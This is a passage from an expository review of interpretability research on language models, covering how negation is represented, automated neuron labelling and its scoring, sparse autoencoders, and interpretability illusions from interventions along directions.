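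| Restored components | Average shift | Average shift for random controls |
|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the neurons account for about a quarter of the change in preference. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects (46.1%), so the effects of the heads and neurons seem to partly overlap. A smaller Gemma model gave similar results, with shifts of 22.0% for the selected neurons and −0.3% for random ones.

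The contrast with random neurons is striking, but the comparison somewhat favours the selected neurons. A random neuron may have almost the same activation with and without the negation, so restoring it would have little or no effect. A stricter control would use random neurons whose activations change as much as those of the selected neurons.

"Negation" is also a doubtful label for the selected neurons. They tend to promote the same few answers within a category, whatever the original answer was. In an example about colours, they promote "blue" and suppress "red". This helps when negation should rule out "red", but not when it should rule out "blue". The models repeated the original answer more often when it was the one they favoured under negation.

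The selected neurons also vary with the subject of the question. Yoon and colleagues made a separate list of the top 256 neurons for each of 72 groups of questions, such as those about one kind of fact. On average, these lists shared only 21.5% of their neurons with the overall list. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but a neuron that matters for negated questions about capitals may still not matter for those about occupations.

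Doubling the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons made the original answer less likely by 8.26 nats (natural-log units) and the alternative less likely by 1.06 nats. In this test, then, the neurons mainly suppress the original answer. Where the model had wrongly repeated its answer, the same intervention reduced repetition from 100% to 58.6%. The neurons were active in these failures, but too weakly to change the answer.

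### Competing accounts of negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a different account of both the mechanism and the failures. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 162 questions, each phrased four ways, with prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a …". The model preferred the correct one of two answers for 95.2% of the prompts without negation, but for only 50.5% of those with it. Adding the negation still shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time.

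The researchers then disabled attention by allowing the last token to attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. Disabling it in a few layers around layer 14 made the model worse at negation, while disabling it around layer 17 made it better. Disabling it from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. They conclude that middle layers process negation correctly and that later attention steps override the result by promoting familiar associations, such as "bird" after "fly". The 67.8% slightly overstates the improvement, because the layer was chosen for its accuracy on these same prompts.

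Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether a model suppresses the negated concept or constructs a new one, such as "solid" from "not gas". They translated the output of the middle attention steps into the words it would make more or less likely. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one of the most promoted words was related to the constructed concept. In more than 30%, one of the most suppressed words was related to the negated concept. They infer that models do both, but that construction is more important.

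The two percentages are not entirely comparable. "Not in Asia" covers most of the world, so a list of promoted words is more likely to match it by chance than a list of suppressed words is to match "Asia". The interventions show that these attention steps matter for negation, but the evidence for construction comes from reading their output rather than altering it.

Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to a correction that is too weak, while Zhou and colleagues attribute them to later steps that counteract the correction. Both explanations could be right, especially since one study let models answer freely and the other compared two fixed answers. Neither study reduces negation to one neuron. In both accounts, information about "not" reaches other words in the prompt before it affects the answer, which is another reason not to look for negation only in BERT's CLS token.

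A third study places negation in a few attention heads of GPT-2 Small, mainly in layers 4 to 6, but its results are difficult to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, define the score

NES = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated),

where t is the same target word in both contexts. They count a positive score as a failure. But a positive score means that the word became less likely after the negation, which is usually the correct response. "France" should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". By their definition GPT-2 failed on every example about capitals, with an average score of 2.04, although this means the target was typically almost eight times less likely after the negation.

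Ablating the selected heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues interpret this as a loss of sensitivity to negation, but by the formula a higher score means greater sensitivity. On 360 sentence pairs from an outside dataset, ablation instead lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The researchers acknowledge the reversal and suggest that the heads may favour affirmative statements in one dataset while amplifying words such as "not" in the other. Ablating random heads had little effect, so the selected heads do seem to influence predictions after a negation. This is not enough evidence to call them negation heads, especially since the effect on the outside data was so small.

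### Information in negative values

Many interventions, like most concept labels, focus on high activations. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that some feed-forward neurons do important work at the other end of their range. A pre-activation is a neuron's value before the nonlinear function, which in BERT and in the Pythia models is

g(x) = xΦ(x),

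where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This function maps −0.5 to about −0.15 and −3 to about −0.004, so a later step can still distinguish them. Neither value would put a sentence anywhere near the top of a ranking by activation.

The researchers selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, and replaced only their negative values with zero:

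a ← max(a, 0).

Kong and colleagues tested this change on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In all three, it noticeably reduced accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Changing random neurons had much less effect. As a stricter control, they applied the same change to enough other neurons to damage general word prediction equally, which took between 20% and 50% of each layer. Grammatical accuracy remained largely intact, so general damage does not explain the result.

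Altering the selected neurons was especially harmful for words such as "any" and "ever", whose use depends on negation. Altering them in just the first four layers of Llama increased errors on these words by 20%. The neurons do not seem specific to negation, though, because performance also worsened on subject-verb agreement and several other constructions.

For one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, the researchers looked for pairs of tokens whose input vectors were similar but whose pre-activations were far apart. Most of the top ten pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of them both pre-activations were negative. If the few sentences with high positive values were about football, a reader might label the neuron "sports" and miss that it helps to separate prepositions from articles.

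Nobody has reported the same test on BERT, though it would be simple to run because a researcher can alter the two halves of a neuron's range separately. For a supposed "sports" neuron, setting the positive pre-activations to zero should affect the words BERT predicts in match reports. Setting the negative ones to zero should have little effect on grammar or on unrelated texts. If it affected either, the label would describe only part of what the neuron does.

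## Labels written and scored by language models

BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, far too many for researchers to label and test by hand. Since 2023, they have increasingly used language models for both tasks. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues applied the best-known method to every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 48 layers and 6,400 of these neurons per layer, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

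### From activations to a label and a score

The method uses GPT-4 twice. As the explainer, GPT-4 reads the texts that activate a neuron most, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short label. As the simulator, it receives the label and some new text, but no activations, and predicts the activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

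r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²),

where i runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words of "The striker scored after lunch" are 0, 4, 3, 0 and 0. Given the label "sports", the simulator might predict 0, 8, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.98, because it ignores the overall scale of the predictions. Given the label "food", the simulator might predict 8 for "lunch" and 0 for everything else, and the correlation would be −0.40.

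Most labels score poorly. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 480 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The average score was 0.12. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores are lower for neurons in later layers and much lower when the model under study is larger.

### Precautions against labels that fit only the top examples

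Bills and colleagues scored each label on texts that the explainer had not seen. Half were texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and half were random. Random texts alone would be more representative, but most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample contains few activations to predict.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an announcement with the same title as the paper, reports that GPT-4 suggested texts that might contradict a label, then revised the label based on the neuron's activations on those texts. This raised the scores, but GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by people.

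A third check tested the effect on GPT-2 XL's output. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and computed

1 − D(simulated) / D(average).

Here D(simulated) measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) measures the shift when the neuron's average activation replaces them. If these are 0.02 and 0.08, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the label is no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation. This check takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

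However, the test texts came from the same corpus as the explainer's examples, so a label that fails on other corpora, like neuron 221's, could still pass. Including texts with strong activations also gave an advantage to labels written from top examples.

### A half-wrong label with a perfect score

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how little the random texts can reveal. The original score used ten texts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The top texts all contain "2000", so the simulator predicts them correctly. The error can come to light only if a random text contains "2001". If a share n of all texts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five does is

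1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n.

If n = 0.1% of texts contain "2001", five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score although it is wrong about half of what it covers. Using 1,000 random texts would raise the chance to 63%, but it is much more efficient to write a few sentences that contain "2001". Similarly, the label "sports" could score highly for a neuron that activates only on football, because five random texts will rarely mention rowing.

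EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, yet such labels tend to score well under simulation because they cover everything that activates the unit. "Negation" would also be too broad, since the unit does not activate on "don't go". Bills and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4's labels were often too broad.

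### Testing for all and only the labelled inputs

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons activate on all the inputs that fit their labels and on no others, which is the exclusivity claim. They used two measures:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label),

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron).

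Precision is low when a label is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are high. In the earlier example, 40 of 50 sports sentences strongly activated a neuron, but so did 95 other sentences. The label "sports" has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.43.

About 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, the top 0.6%, had an original score of at least 0.8, and the researchers randomly chose 300 of them. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. They checked these sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

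Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels about the form of words, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels. F1 was zero when labels and neurons were matched at random, so the labels do contain information. But even among the highest-scoring labels, about a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit the label.

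F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher score did not indicate a better label among these neurons. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

The test may also be too strict because it counts any activation above zero, however weak. A neuron might respond strongly to its labelled concept and faintly to many other things, and these faint responses would lower its recall. A higher threshold could raise recall but would probably lower precision.

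Some of the errors suggest better labels. One neuron had the label "days of the week" but also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on days of the week without "on" before them. Something like "names after 'on'" would fit better. Another neuron, with the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly when the researchers replaced words such as "minor" with their opposites. They found errors involving opposites in at least 6 of the 100 labels they inspected. Most errors, however, involved inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of their own, which suggests that the neurons are polysemantic.

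Vague wording makes such tests harder. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". With a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", a tester has to decide whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language instead, much as Mu and Andreas did with logical formulas. Neither kind of label helps if a neuron encodes something that people have no concept for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network even if it has no natural human description.

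### Choosing neurons to alter by their labels

If labels identify the neurons a model uses for a concept, altering those neurons should change how the model handles that concept. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which replace neurons' activations on one input with their activations on another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If the altered neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

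The researchers chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which cover about 80,000 of the labels. For each task, they made 256 pairs of inputs from at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly. They then altered between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, choosing them by the scores of labels that matched the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept's words, or at random.

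On most tasks, altering neurons chosen by their labels changed the output about as often as altering random ones, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better on all the tasks. In the first layer, altering the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely had 80% of the effect of altering the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task on which altering a single neuron changed the output as expected.

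The comparison somewhat favours selection by activation, because the researchers measured those activations on the test inputs. A label can also be accurate when the neuron has no effect on the task. Still, the labels would have been little help to someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles places.

### Sanity checks for scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 ways to score a label, using neurons and other units from image and language models. The researchers started with inputs that people had marked as containing a concept or not. In one check, they randomly deleted half of the positive marks, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they added enough random positive marks to double the total, as if the label were too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell.

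| Method of scoring | Score fell after deletions | Score fell after additions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
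| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Recall always fails the second check. It considers only inputs that activate the neuron, so additional marks can raise it but never lower it. The common practice of asking people whether a label fits the top examples measures only recall, so it fails too.

The two rows for correlation show that the weakness of the original simulation score comes from the choice of texts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 0.1% of texts that contain a concept. If the number of texts marked as containing the concept doubles, the correlation over all texts drops from 1 to about 0.71. But a sample of 25 random texts has only about a 2.5% chance of including a wrongly marked one, and the 25 texts with the highest activations include none, so the score usually stays the same. The problem is much smaller for concepts present in more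 than 10% of inputs. For these, every method except recall passed the second check in simulations with idealised neurons.

The paper also tested the methods on units with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier. It measured how reliably each method scored correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, while correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66. The paper recommends the five methods at the bottom of the table but warns that cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that a score can detect these two kinds of error.

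### Better labels and better scores

A label's score can be high or low for reasons other than its accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested neurons whose published scores were all above 0.35. When they had GPT-4 write new labels and GPT-3.5 simulate the activations, the average score was 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain part of the drop, and selection may explain another part, since some neurons probably exceeded 0.35 by luck.

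Five of the researchers also rated labels for neurons from the same group without knowing which prompt had produced each label. They gave the labels from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. A reader may therefore be satisfied with a label that predicts activations poorly.

Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the labels by simplifying the explainer's input. Their best prompt gave the plain text followed by the most strongly activating tokens, instead of listing an activation beside every token. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and human ratings rose too. The two increases together are better evidence of an improvement than either alone. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the change made no significant difference.

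A neuron whose label scores very high may still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, although its label scored 0.93. Another neuron, whose label scored 0.79, responded to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The neurons examined in the paper had subunits that included some for sports scores and some for cell biology.

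### Several labels for one neuron

A neuron that responds to both football and recipes needs a label for each, because "football" alone is too narrow and "things people enjoy" is too broad. *Circuit Insights* describes a method that samples texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and writes a label for each cluster. Because the number of clusters is fixed, even a neuron with one meaning gets five labels.

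In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of labels vary between neurons. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron most, then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "the text contains the symbol #". An algorithm groups similar conditions and picks a representative label from each group. GPT-4o then revises each label up to five times, writing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

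| Model and layer | Labels per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 2.48 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 5 | 2.29 | 0.489 | 0.589 |

Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The version without revision has just as many labels, so this comparison does not show that several labels are better than one. The method also selects labels for their simulation scores, so a gain in those scores is weaker evidence of accuracy than a gain on an independent test such as F1. The researchers chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, so the neurons were not typical.

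An example in *NeuronScope* shows that more labels do not always make a description more precise. An older method had labelled a neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Rolla and Corvallis. *NeuronScope* gave it three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and populated places anywhere in the world. The third label includes nearly everything covered by the other two, so the number of labels does not show how many distinct meanings the neuron has. The third label is also broader than the original, so if the neuron does not respond to Paris or Nairobi, the new description is less precise than the old one.

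### Labels from a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method whose first stage uses a neuron's weights instead of its top-activating texts. A feed-forward neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the hidden state. Multiplying either set of weights by the matrix that the model uses to predict words gives one number for every word in the vocabulary. If a few related words have very high numbers and the rest are near zero, the neuron probably has a specific function.

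The researchers measure this with kurtosis, the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, where z is a word's number, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one word in 100 has the value 1 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is about 98. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector v that is close to w but has a higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + K(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

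where K is the kurtosis and λ sets its importance. It then excludes the words that stand out most and repeats the search, up to 50 times, to find other functions of the same neuron. A language model labels each resulting vector.

To test the labels for input weights, the researchers had a language model write 40 sentences that fit each label and 40 that did not. A label passed if the sentences that fit it activated the neuron significantly more on average than the others. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's labels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of labels from sparse autoencoder features. When the researchers combined a neuron's labels into one description, it won comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions from methods that use activating texts.

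This test is fairly easy to pass. It compares average activations, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that such comparisons often fail to detect when a label is too narrow. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, although a test at the 5% level should pass only about 5% of labels unrelated to the neuron. ROTATE's labels also still depend partly on a corpus. The search uses only weights, but the model that writes the labels also receives texts from The Pile on which each vector has its highest values.

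### Automated labels for BERT

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, applied automated labelling to BERT-base. They did not label single neurons. They used 1,500 directions from an earlier study, which had learned them from BERT's hidden states, and averaged each direction's value over the tokens of a text. (Researchers have since applied similar labelling to sparse autoencoder features in much larger models, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes.)

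The method ranks three-word phrases from a corpus, and GPT-3 writes five candidate labels from a random selection of the top phrases. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit the label and ten that do not. The score is the difference between the average values for the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the label. For BERT, the average score was 1.77, and scores were lower in later layers.

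Two of these labels are close to "sports" and "negation". A direction that helped a classifier sort news headlines had the label "professional sports teams", and one that helped classify film reviews had the label "a negative statement, usually in the form of not or nor". The second label doesn't show whether the direction tracks negation or just those two words. The score doesn't show this either, since GPT-3's sentences for such a label would presumably contain "not" or "nor". Three-word phrases are also too short to show how far a negation extends.

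Singh and colleagues report that their labels outscored human-written labels in 61% of cases, averaging 1.6 against 1.0. But their method chooses the best of five candidates by this same score, while the human labellers were not trying to maximise it. The score is again a difference in averages, so it may also favour labels that are too narrow.

A separate test shows how much the labels depend on the corpus. The researchers built 54 artificial text functions with known meanings, such as "sports". When the phrases came from a dataset that matched the function, 88% of the labels were correct, compared with 67% when the dataset was chosen at random.

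No one appears to have published simulation scores for single BERT neurons. The method would need changes, because *NeuronScope*, for example, tells the explainer that an activation can depend only on earlier words, whereas BERT's activations also depend on later ones. Scoring a final CLS neuron would also take many more texts, because it has only one activation per sentence. ROTATE could in principle label BERT's feed-forward neurons, which have their own input and output weights, but it would not apply directly to the hidden-state neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which have no such weights.

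## Whether combinations of neurons carry more reliable labels

Singh and colleagues gave the labels closest to "sports" and "negation" in BERT to directions (combinations of neurons), not to single neurons. Many researchers expect this to be typical. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept along its own direction. In superposition these directions overlap, so one neuron responds to several concepts. If that is right, neuron labels fail because single neurons are the wrong unit to label.

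Random directions in BERT produce patterns in the sentences that activate them most as readily as neurons do, so labelling directions instead of neurons is not enough. Researchers also need a way to find the meaningful directions among infinitely many. If they have sentences labelled for a concept, they can average the activation vectors of the sentences with the concept and subtract the average for those without it. To find directions without choosing the concepts beforehand, they mostly use sparse autoencoders.

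### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a few directions at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f sets most of the numbers in z to zero. Researchers call each column of W_dec a feature. A feature is a direction in the original network's activations, and the matching number in z is the feature's activation. Autoencoders have far more features than the layer has neurons. At a common ratio of 32 to 1, BERT-base's 768 hidden-state neurons would give 24,576 features.

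Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second term, weighted by λ, grows with the total activation of the features, so it favours reconstructions with little activation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes three features: sport along (0.6, 0.8), negation along (1, 0) and cookery along (0, 1). If a sentence produces the activations (3, 4), they could come from sport at strength 5, or from negation at strength 3 and cookery at strength 4. Both explanations fit exactly.

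| Explanation | Rebuilt vector | Total feature activation | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport at 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Negation at 3 and cookery at 4 | (3, 4) | 7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 responds to sport and negation, and neuron 2 to sport and cookery, so both are polysemantic although each feature has one meaning. When both neurons are active, the autoencoder's loss favours sport because it accounts for the activity with one feature instead of two. However, a negated sentence from a recipe could produce exactly the same vector, and the autoencoder would then wrongly report sport. The method relies on such combinations being rare.

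Autoencoders and linear probes can fail on combinations of features that were missing from their training data. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Even an autoencoder trained on the true feature values fails on inputs that combine 1 and 3. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination separately for each input, succeeds. Linear probes also fail on new combinations when there are more features than neurons. If the training text seldom combined sport with negation, an autoencoder or linear probe could therefore assign the wrong features to "The keeper did not save the shot".

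### Tests with known features

An autoencoder can also rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of these types found only three directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a true feature. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the true features.

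Concepts in text differ greatly in frequency, so the researchers also made some artificial features more common than others. All four types of autoencoder now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. On this evidence, an autoencoder is much more likely to find a direction for "not" than for curling. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real concepts, and nobody knows whether a real layer has as many features per dimension as this test, which used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

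### Good label scores from random parts

No one has a list of a real network's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the main comparison, each feature's direction in the restricted autoencoders started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from their top-activating passages. A second copy used each label to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of them did, and the predictions were right 90% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 87% for the restricted one. The two were also about equal, scoring 0.72 and 0.73, in a test of changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

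These results are less damaging than they look because the restriction is loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. With the directions fixed completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

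Another version, the closest parallel to the random directions in BERT, fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. Only about 30% of its features had a label score above 0.7. So training seems to improve the features, but a high label score is weak evidence that training has found the right ones.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model label 100 features from each. Among the larger models, label scores were similar for the randomised and trained versions, while among the smaller ones the trained versions had a clearer advantage. Scores fell almost to chance only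 in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which token it receives, so a feature can detect that token. The features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature could therefore score highly for the label "the word 'not'" without any learned representation of negation. It would be harder for a feature to score highly for "sports" in this way if the test passages shared a topic but no vocabulary.

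### Features on new wording and new data

A sports feature should stay active when a writer replaces "match" with "game". Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model write 50 versions of each input with one word replaced by a synonym. Across five autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, 66% to 73% of active features stayed the same on average. Unrelated pairs of texts in the study shared less than 35%, but the researchers had selected them for low overlap.

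Some of this change is appropriate, because a feature for the word "match" should switch off when the word disappears. The researchers also checked the features with the highest and lowest activations individually, and no synonym switched any of them on or off. Labels on strongly active features may therefore be fairly stable, even though the full list of features active in a sentence is not.

New datasets are a harder test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On data like that used to select them, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for linear probes. This gap is unsurprising because a probe's direction is fitted to the labelled examples, while a feature's direction is already fixed. On other datasets, accuracy varied widely. A few features matched the probe on one of them, and the probes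 sometimes failed too. A direction's apparent meaning can therefore depend on the dataset, as neuron 221's did on the corpus.

Finding a direction doesn't settle how to label it, because automated labelling has the same problems for directions as for neurons. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, point out that labels for features tend to be too broad and overlook that a feature can still have several meanings. Neuronpedia lists four labels for one feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, ranging from "not followed by descriptive words" to "explicit grammatical negation in sentences". For another feature in the same layer, it lists the label "negation and punctuation" from one language model and a description of common function words from another.

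### Directions and features for negation

Negation has the best evidence for a label on a direction, though in decoders rather than BERT. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six models that translate between languages. They used minimal pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". For each language, they averaged the difference between the hidden states h over 150 pairs:

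d = average of (h_negated − h_affirmative).

While a model translated other sentences, they changed the hidden state at every token of the source sentence by the rule

h ← h + αd.

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. The output also had to be in the right language and keep the rest of the meaning to count as a success. Random directions almost never succeeded. The English direction added negation to 48–100% of sentences, depending on the model and source language, and removed it from 77–99%. In the three models tested further, it also worked for Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates of at least 85%. No result for a single BERT neuron is nearly this consistent across texts.

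The researchers then looked for a single sparse autoencoder feature with the same function. They found one in each of three models, but the features respond to different things. The table gives the success rates on English sentences.

| Model | The feature is mostly active on | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Negation words, such as "not" | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Other words in negated sentences | 83.8% | 91.0% |
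| Qwen3.5 9B | Both | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The label "negation" could fit all three features, but "the word 'not' and its translations" would fit the Gemma feature at least as well. The intervention can't distinguish between these labels, because a model that receives a false signal that the source sentence contains "not" will put a negation in the translation whether the signal represents a word or a meaning.

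Nguyen and colleagues also made unusually large changes, moving the hidden state along each feature by four times the length of d. In the same layer of Gemma, adding 4d put a negation into 97% of English sentences, but adding 2d did so in only 9%. Such large shifts were not always necessary. In Qwen, 2d added negation almost as often as 4d (95% against 97%), and in Gemma, halving the shift made little difference to how often it removed negation (81% against 86%).

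In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence into English without using "not", for example by writing "unwilling". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of these, so subtraction does more than delete "not" from the English text. But the Chinese sentences all contained an ordinary negation word. Nguyen and colleagues leave source sentences that express negation through prefixes such as "un-" or verbs such as "fail" to future work.

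In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B with invented words so that it could not rely on facts it already knew. A model may know that a robin is a bird, but not whether a dax is a wug. They report a small set of features in layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and they could reverse the model's logical answer by altering these features. Ablating features in earlier layers weakened the later ones by about 40%. GPT-2 Small performed almost at chance on similar tasks.

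Familiar facts can't explain the result because the nouns are invented, and a detector for "not" alone can't explain it because the negative expressions vary. The features could still respond to negative expressions in general rather than to the meaning of the sentence. Sentences with double negation or "not only" would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### A direction that opens an unused pathway

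Intervening on a direction can change the output in the expected way even though the network does not normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion. It differs from the illusion in BERT, which comes from reading the top-activating sentences.

An interchange along a direction v, scaled to length 1, replaces only the part of the activation vector that lies along v. If h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, the patched activation is

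h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. Let x be 1 if a sentence is about sport and −1 if it isn't. The network sets

h = (x, x, 0) and output = h₁ + 2h₃,

so its output always equals x. Neuron 1 carries the information. Neuron 2 has the same activation but is disconnected, because the output ignores it. Neuron 3 is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but is always zero.

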